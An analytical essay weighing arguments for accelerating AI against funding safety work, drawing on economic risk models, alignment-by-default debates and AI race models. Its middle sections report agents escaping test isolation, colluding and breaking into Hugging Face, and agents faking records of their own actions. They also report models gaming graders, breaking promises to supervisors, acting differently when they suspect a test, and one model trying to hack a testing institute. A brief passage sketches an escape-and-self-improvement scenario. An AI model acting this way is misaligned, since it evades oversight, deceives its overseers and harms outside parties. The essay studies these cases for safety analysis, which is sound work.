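Barnett has also used utilitarianism to argue for acceleration. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it. If AIs can be conscious, computers might one day run far more minds than the number of people the Earth can support, and building such AIs sooner would increase the population. Barnett suspects that many who put human survival ahead of this increase are being loyal to their species without admitting it. He grants that a utilitarian could still favour delay because they think AIs would lack experiences or would suffer, but he sees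 little evidence for either claim.

There is also little evidence that AIs would have good lives. Even if they would, by Bostrom's arithmetic, starting their civilisation a year earlier would add about a billionth to its total wellbeing, while making their lives 1% better would add a hundredth. A utilitarian who wanted vast numbers of AIs should therefore care far more about what they will be like than about when they arrive. Barnett replies that the effects of present choices probably fade over such long periods. If they do, the case for a vast AI population also weakens, and the decision again depends on the effects on people alive today.

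### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Those people might gain wealth as well as health. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for both.

In his first model, society chooses to run a powerful AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at rate *g*, from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*). The AI also brings a constant risk δ of extinction each year, so the probability of surviving is e^(−δ*T*). Society wants the highest expected utility, which is the probability of survival multiplied by *u*(*c*), the utility of consuming *c*. It should stop when

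*v*(*c*) = *g* / δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / [*u*′(*c*) × *c*].

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, *g*/δ is 10. Society should then keep running the AI until *v* rises from 6 to 10. It rises because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from an extra dollar.

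How quickly *v* rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. With today's consumption set to 1, *v* is then 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, utility has an upper limit, and *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

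The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not start the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The model therefore can't show whether AI is worth the risk, but it shows that a difference of one percentage point in annual risk can change the answer.

His second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at launch and adds medicine. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10%, and the death rate may fall to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Society should accept the gamble if the risk is below

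δ* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI),

where *U* is the total discounted utility of everyone who lives. The highest acceptable risks are as follows.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Halving the death rate raises it to 29%, because longer life and the risk of extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". These results weaken the argument of accelerationists who promise mainly abundance. Unless people value great wealth much more than economists usually assume, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine.

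Jones also found that caring more about the future can favour AI. When he lowered the discount rate and assumed AI would deliver infinite consumption, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 fell to 3.1% if AI did nothing for health, but rose to 91% if it halved the death rate. He explains this with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population in every later generation, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

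This is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because Bostrom and Jones compare different choices. Bostrom assumed that a delayed technology would still arrive, so waiting a year loses only a year of its benefits. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so refusing it deprives every later generation of longer lives. His figures therefore count against a permanent ban, but they don't show that society should launch an AI with a 20% risk if another year's work would lower the risk to 19%. By the break-even calculation, society should wait, because the one-point reduction exceeds the 0.62 points needed to justify a year's delay.

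Jones acknowledges that spending on safety may lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, at which point calculations like his apply. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found some worthwhile pauses that were missing from his original table of results.

Jones also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also ends families, cultures and the projects people hoped others would continue. On that view, the acceptable risk is lower than the levels in his tables.

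### The best date for people alive today

More than twenty years after ranking safety above speed, Bostrom (2026) asked in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what would be best for existing people alone. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. Bostrom compares deciding whether to build it to deciding whether to have risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first.

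He first compares launching now with never launching. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to 33%.

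The 97% figure is easy to misuse. Like Jones's second model, it compares AI now with no AI ever. It also concerns average life expectancy, which doesn't show who gets the extra years. An AI that killed 96% of people and gave the remaining 4% a life expectancy of 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement.

Bostrom then lets people wait. Safety work shrinks the initial risk *p*₀ at a rate *r*, while a fraction *m*₀ of people die each year before the launch and a smaller fraction *m*₁ after it. The wait that gives the most expected years of life is

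*t** = (1/*r*) × ln [*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
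| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Each year's reduction is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% reduction takes a risk of 20% down to 18% after one year. Waiting has little point if safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very fast. Long waits make sense only when the rate of progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

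Bostrom tests these results by changing his assumptions. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting the future at 3% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Also accounting for people's dislike of gambling with their lives raises it to 8.4.

Bostrom's assumption about death rates is less visible but matters more. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone the same 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. The actual annual death rate is 0.77%, because most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old. His model therefore makes short delays look more than three times as deadly as they are. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.77% in his formula raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true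 answer is a little lower because people age while they wait, but still much closer to a decade than to eight months.

Bostrom's more detailed models also allow for caution. He expects safety work to go fastest after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore suggests building the system quickly and being ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the decision to launch depends on safety tests, which always improve the expected result. They lead to an earlier launch if the system passes and a later one if it fails.

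In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. His most important objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

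Consent matters more because people's interests conflict. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. If the people who control a launch think mainly of themselves, they may choose an earlier date than would be best for humanity.

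In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a general endorsement of acceleration, even though it sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a larger moral question and would not defend the view that only existing people matter. His paper does not support any particular policy, including launching superintelligence as soon as possible regardless of the risk.

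### From delay to safety funding

All these calculations measure the harm from delay, so they count against a safety project only if it slows AI down. A grant for research on existing models causes no deaths through delay if developers carry on at full speed.

If a project delays AI, *D*/*N* is the reduction in extinction risk needed to offset the delay. Suppose a safety test holds back a launch by a week. Even if AI would prevent every death, the test saves as many lives as the delay loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.015 percentage points, or about 1 in 7,000. A campaign for a ten-year moratorium would need to achieve a reduction several hundred times as large, so an accelerationist can reasonably oppose the campaign and support the test. How often safety work slows AI and whether slowing it deliberately would be worthwhile are separate questions.

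Bostrom's model gives even people who want AI soon a reason to fund safety research. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years and launch with a risk of 19%. If better research made the risk fall by 90% a year, the best plan would be to wait 1.7 years and launch with a risk of about 1%. People would get the benefits nearly eight years sooner, and their life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to 1,330.

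Faster safety research can push the best launch date back. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1% a year, but to wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year. Life expectancy would still rise with the faster rate, from 700 years to 910, because waiting would reduce the risk by more. An accelerationist who cares about saving lives should therefore welcome that research, even though it would make delay more attractive.

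Bostrom seems to see safety funding this way. He lists many ways a push for a pause could backfire, including secret projects, military control and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He also says AI companies might respond by marginalising safety researchers and cutting their resources. He mentions more money for AI safety as one of the few good side effects he can imagine from a failed campaign for a pause.

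## Will AI be safe without a special effort?

The benefit of safety work depends partly on how dangerous AI would be without it. Bostrom's tables start from risks of 5%, 20% and 50%. People who expect ordinary development to produce aligned AI think all three figures are far too high. If they are right, safety research can reduce the risk only slightly.

"Ordinary development" can mean very different amounts of work. A company that makes no effort trains a model to be capable and does nothing about its aims. A company that makes ordinary commercial effort does what it takes to make a product people will buy. For example, programmers complain when a coding model deletes the tests it should have passed, so its maker has a reason to fix the fault. Dedicated effort aims to prevent serious harm, including harm from faults that customers never notice. Evidence that commercial effort is enough would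 weaken the case for safety funding, but it would not show that AI turns out well without any effort.

### Why AI might turn out aligned anyway

Andreessen's argument implies the least need for special effort. He says AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, so it is a tool that is no more likely to come alive than a toaster and has no wants that could set it against its owner.

Andreessen is right that intelligence does not automatically bring a desire for power, but evolution isn't the only process that can make a system persistent. Developers now train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle scores badly, so enough training can produce a model that keeps pursuing a goal despite repeated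 obstacles, whether or not that counts as wanting the goal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, made a more careful argument in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They compared controlling an AI with influencing a person. Parents cannot see inside a child's brain. They can only talk, set an example, reward and punish, and they get one attempt. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network. A training method called gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each number would improve the model's score, then adjusts them all at once. Developers can also copy a model, run the copies through thousands of simulated situations, and go back to an earlier version if training goes wrong. Most people grow up to care about others even though evolution and their parents had much cruder tools, so Belrose and Pope expected developers to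 be able to make AIs that do too.

*AI is easy to control*, by Pope and Belrose, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. It calls this "a tail risk worth considering", as quoted in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by a more pessimistic writer. Even a 1% risk is large, since with 8.3 billion people alive it amounts to 83 million deaths in expectation. Access to a model's workings also helps only if somebody uses it. If AI is easy to control, each dollar of safety work should remove more risk, which is a reason to expect the work to be cheap but no reason to skip it.

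Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at the start-up Mechanize had two more years of experience to draw on when they wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people ended up loving ice cream. They argue that training an AI to be helpful will likewise leave it with aims nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can influence behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network that produces the behaviour. They argue that this is closer to how a brain learns, and that the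 results of an upbringing are fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will probably think so too.

They also point to experience with real models. Millions of people use AI every day, in many situations that its training data never covered, and they rarely catch it plotting against them. The book's examples of "alien drives" include blackmail, flattery and cheating, which are familiar human vices. Models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, without first having to solve alignment.

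Barnett and colleagues also argue that no observation could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, a charge their essay's title refers to. They say the two count a model's bad behavior as evidence of alien aims but suggest that a model that behaves well may be playing a role. They liken this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

This is a partly fair criticism of the book's reasoning, but it supports optimism less than it seems to. Someone who predicts that AI will behave well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, and then turn on people, expects the same early behaviour as someone who predicts that it will always behave well. Good behaviour before that point therefore doesn't favour either prediction. The cookie comparison also leaves out training, since nobody shaped the colleague by scoring her thousands of times on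 how generous she appeared.

Researchers can still test narrower claims. For example, they can study current models to see whether training reliably produces the motives that developers train for. Barnett and colleagues think it does, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree.

### Where Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree

Andreessen also calls the fear of AI untestable. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), an analysis of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, shows how much his case depends on that charge. Andreessen and Yudkowsky both appeared on the podcast in 2023. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises and a conclusion, and a third reconciled their results. For each pair of opposed guests, the models listed the points of conflict and checked whether each would disappear if the speakers settled an earlier one. The paper treats a conflict that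 would remain as a root of the disagreement.

Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether arguments about existential risk make testable claims, and about whether the disaster Yudkowsky fears makes sense. Andreessen sees a contradiction in an AI that is clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule sends it off course. Yudkowsky describes a sequence he considers coherent, in which an AI finds security flaws, uses them to get onto the internet, hides its escape, and improves itself on unmonitored computers until it can kill everyone. Their disagreements about how likely this is, and about what counts as science, follow from the first two.

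Neither man disputes that extinction would be terrible. Truong and colleagues found that people in the extinction debate disagree mostly about how the technology will behave, and little about values. They also compared Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether humanity would get a second chance after the worst kind of failure. If Yampolskiy is right on either point, Mechanize's confidence that faults can be fixed as they appear is misplaced.

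A language model's summary of a long conversation may be tidier than the speaker's thinking, and these guests were not answering one another. But the analysis turns a vague disagreement into questions that evidence can help settle, and some of that evidence became available in 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Without being told to, many agents got around these limits, found a way to exchange messages, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

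OpenAI then gave access to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. They did so even though they acknowledged in their reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem, that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

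The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agents' own actions, although METR saw only small trials of this. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about faking records was always about the scorer, not people.

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had led to the behaviour, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers an explanation. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training reinforced the cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. About 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

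This incident makes Andreessen's position harder to hold. The agents had no evolved drive to survive, and OpenAI owned them, but for days it did not control them. They also showed a combination that he considers contradictory. They were able enough to find unknown security flaws and link them together, yet they kept trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never installed on how they had obtained their answers. Most already had the correct answer, and the effort did not improve their scores.

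Parts of Yudkowsky's sequence could also be tested. Agents found security flaws and used them to reach the internet. But the later steps did not happen, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents planned to secretly improve themselves or kill anyone. Some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. Others rejected a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset.

Mechanize's founders can also find support in this incident. People, too, cheat on impossible exams with help from classmates, and the founders' essay had named reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, among the most plausible future risks from AI. OpenAI found the failure and began fixing it. But fixing faults as they appear works only if someone is looking for them, and this one took a long time to find. An agent left the first note for others on 12 May,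 during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. The alert that led OpenAI to the full story came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

The behaviour has also appeared outside OpenAI's tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, accidentally gave one model a hacking task that had no solution. AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. These cases show that the problem is widespread among developers, but they don't show how often it occurs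 in everyday use, and a test of hacking ability encourages hacking much more than most tasks do.

### Models that learn to please the grader

OpenAI's explanation fits a more general problem. A grader's score is only a stand-in for what developers want, and a model can learn to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a partly trained model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data nearby indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

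Ordinary tests rarely expose reward-seeking, because a model that pursues good grades and a model that shares its developers' aims behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. A firm that wanted to know whether an employee cared about customers or only about the bonus could change the bonus scheme and see how the employee responded. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research did something similar by changing a model's beliefs.

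They made two copies of the same model. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. For the other copy they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, on a coding task that it could finish only by using the tool. The result is a difference between two probabilities:

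grader gap = *P*(breaks promise | grader rewards finishing) − *P*(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty).

A model influenced by neither party's wishes would have a gap of about zero. One that followed the wishes of OpenAI's leaders would have a negative gap, because those leaders always want the opposite of what the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of capabilities training and without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. In separate tests of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its preferences between other authorities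 changed comparatively little, so it was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes how the team checked the method. They trained three versions of another model, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the largest gap corresponded to the favoured party each time.

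The results are limited because o3 was an old model by late 2026, no customer used these versions of it, and the experiment forced a conflict that may be rare in everyday tasks. The early version also broke fewer promises after training on either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone.

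Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in the case for alignment by default. Barnett and colleagues may be right that developers get what they train for, but developers train for a high score from the grader. The precision of gradient descent can then hurt as well as help, since it can fit a model closely to the grader's mistakes. However, the method partly supports Belrose and Pope. Researchers could give two copies of the same model opposite beliefs and compare what they did, which no one could do with a person. That access let them find the problem once they looked for it.

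### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so good results can mislead developers. Højmark and colleagues give examples from tests in which a model was told what its grader preferred. In one, the model treated the stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leaders instead. In another, it sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour is. The risk of such behaviour is one reason the team changed models' beliefs through training.

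Models don't always put their thoughts about a grader into words. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic examined the internal calculations of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

If models often suspected that they were being tested, tests could greatly understate how much they misbehave. In an extreme, invented case, an old model never suspects a test and misbehaves in 40% of scenarios. Its successor suspects a test in 95% of scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 40% of the rest. Testers would record misbehaviour in only 2% of all scenarios, a twentieth of the old model's rate, even though the successor was no safer when it didn't suspect a test.

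Anthropic advises caution about comparing how often different models misbehave in its audits, partly because its testers may not have found the situation most likely to make each model fail.

Testing models before release is only one way to catch misbehaviour. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, also covers monitoring models in use and investigating incidents afterwards. As models get better at recognising tests, developers will have to rely more on these other methods.

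### Why both sides can claim the improvement

Current models follow instructions far better than GPT-1 did. An optimist can take this as proof that misbehaviour is an ordinary engineering fault, which companies fix from one version to the next as they fix crashes. A supporter of safety funding can reply that models improved after people deliberately looked for bad behaviour and worked to remove it. Both accounts can be true. The improvement shows that developers can make models behave better, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 would have behaved if OpenAI hadn't tried.

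The o3 experiment comes closest to showing what happens with no effort. Without safety training, the model became more inclined to put satisfying the grader above its developers' wishes as training went on. The model behind the Hugging Face attack is a less direct test because OpenAI had already invested heavily in finding and closing off ways to cheat, but complex cheating still increased during its training. On this evidence, a developer who trains a capable agent by reinforcement learning should not expect it to be aligned if nobody works on its aims.

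Ordinary commercial effort has a much better record, and some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's own inquiry. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model would attack the computer systems around it. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. Protections that a company builds for its customers can evidently improve safety a lot.

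In July, OpenAI had not applied those protections to the tests that the attack came from, and it had not turned on the software it used elsewhere to monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The main model was only for internal research, so no customer would have complained about its behavior. A company that protects only what it sells can leave powerful models less protected during development.

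Dedicated safety effort has so far been useful mainly for finding problems. Apollo's experiment with o3 and METR's investigation found behaviour that no customer had reported. It is less clear how much of the repair work counts as dedicated. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, extended its monitoring and moved staff to security and alignment. But a company also has selfish reasons to stop its models from attacking other firms, so OpenAI's response doesn't show how much of the repair the market would have produced alone.

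An accelerationist can reasonably infer from this record that companies will fix many of the faults customers notice, even without help from donors. There is much less reason to expect them to fix a model that behaves well because it predicts that it will be graded, since its customers would have nothing to complain about as long as the grading continued.

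## Do AI companies already have reason enough to make AI safe?

Companies have reasons to care about safety besides customer complaints. An accident loses a company money and harms its reputation, courts can award damages to people who were never its customers, and skilled staff can leave for an employer they trust more. An accelerationist can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that nobody outside the companies needs to pay for safety, because the companies have so much to lose.

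OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in partly supports this argument. According to Fortune (2026), the company deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in and began isolating its test environments.

Customers sometimes reward a company for its principles. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports, citing Axios, that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. But customers also want the most capable product. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) points out that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models when OpenAI cancelled a new model over safety concerns in September 2026. Hardly any customers can tell whether a company has cut the risk of a disaster from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

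### The race to the top

Staff know more than customers do, and Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition for staff makes the whole industry more careful. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it sometimes works through customers and the media too.

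Policies on dangerous capabilities spread from company to company. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required it to add safeguards if a model acquired certain abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Recruits may not have caused this spread, since the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

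Companies can also lower their safety standards. Anthropic has since rewritten its own pledge and, according to the headline in Atlas Daily, says it will race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He admits to a tension in his strategy too, because the leading company has the most influence on the others, but its lead speeds up the whole field.

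The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good bargain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that the recruiting effect is usually good, though he suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that even the best company's standards are far too low to justify the extra speed. Amodei offers no figures, so the strength of the effect is unclear. It should work best for practices that candidates have heard of and admire, and it gives a company little reason to pay for an expensive precaution that outsiders don't know about.

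### What the charters require

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are public benefit corporations, which must pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The public can't enforce these words. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated benefit, but the law doesn't say how much weight to give each. It protects directors if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. In a listed company, $2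 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed its restructuring. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. But the directors still decide how much safety is enough, and they may also have to decide whether something like the budget for alignment research counts as a safety question.

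A benefit charter mostly helps directors who already want to be careful. A board that delays a profitable model because it looks dangerous can cite the charter to an angry shareholder. But a board that releases the model can usually cite the charter too, by saying that humanity will benefit from having the model sooner.

### Where the incentive runs out

Even a well-run company that acts only in its owners' interest will refuse some safety measures that the world badly needs. In an invented example, a company worth $1 trillion could spend $20 billion to cut by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and cost the world $50 trillion. The spending would save its owners an expected $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), half of what it costs them, so the company would refuse. But it would save the world an expected $500 billion, 25 times the cost.

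More generally, suppose a safety measure reduces the chance of disaster by Δ*p*, the company is worth *W*, and the loss to the world from a disaster is *L*. The company gains from the measure only if it costs less than Δ*p* × *W*, while the world gains if it costs less than Δ*p* × *L*. In the example, the owners bear 2% of the loss, so they have 2% of the incentive they ought to have.

The company would still buy any measure of this kind that cost less than $10 billion. Self-interest also works much better for smaller accidents. If the disaster would cost $100 billion and a court could make the company pay all of it, its owners and the public would want the same precautions. Self-interest fails for measures that cost between $10 billion and $500 billion, and the failure gets worse as the possible disaster gets larger.

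Liability law can't fix this, although some accelerationists rely on it instead of regulation. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but not their houses or savings. A court could order the company to pay $50 trillion, but it could collect only about $1 trillion. Limited liability also makes some gambles attractive. If releasing a model would add $15 billion to the company's value but carry a 1% chance of the same $50 trillion disaster, then on average its owners would gain $5 billion while the world as a whole would lose about $485 billion.

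Amodei wants to keep existing liability but doesn't think it is enough alone, and Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees. Courts also have to establish who caused the harm, which may be difficult if a criminal used the model or if copies of several companies' models were involved, and the worst disasters might leave no courts to hear a case.

AI companies' directors and shareholders would die in an extinction too, so they have a powerful motive to avoid one. This is a good reason to doubt that any of them is indifferent to the danger. But people who weigh only their own lives against their own fortunes may accept a risk that most of the other eight billion people would not.

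Outside funding can help without paying the full cost of a safeguard. Suppose university researchers found a way to provide the $20 billion safeguard for $9 billion. The company would then buy it out of self-interest, and the world would get the full benefit. Because companies respond to incentives, a grant that made precautions cheaper could do good far out of proportion to its size.

### What competition adds

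The example leaves out rivals, who can make a company less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

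A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

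*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, which gives *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams end up with a 50% chance of disaster and five teams with 80%. If the teams mind losing half as much, the danger disappears with two teams and falls to 60% with five.

The teams are rational and none of them wants a disaster. In the two-team race, each can expect a payoff of 0.25, and would get 0.5 if both took every precaution. But if only one team took every precaution, its rival could exploit this by taking fewer.

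The model assumes that safety work always slows development, which is often false. A company that learns to stop its AI systems from faking results gets a better and safer product. The model also leaves out customers and courts, and assumes that teams choose their precautions only once. Later models relax some of these assumptions.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a team that ignores safety may be found out, in which case nobody adopts its product. Otherwise, teams share the market in proportion to their speed. If ignoring safety doubles a team's speed, it gets two thirds of the market against one careful rival when it isn't found out, compared with half if it had been careful too. Ignoring safety therefore raises its expected share as long as the chance of being found out is below 25%. Outsiders who test models raise that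 chance, which gives companies more economic reason to be careful.

People may not always take more care when they have more to lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race. An unsafe move advanced a player one and a half steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but it made a setback more likely if that player won or tied. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. That finding came from an unplanned analysis, and the players were volunteers in a game, not company directors, but the results are a reason not to assume that a company with more to lose will always take more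 care.

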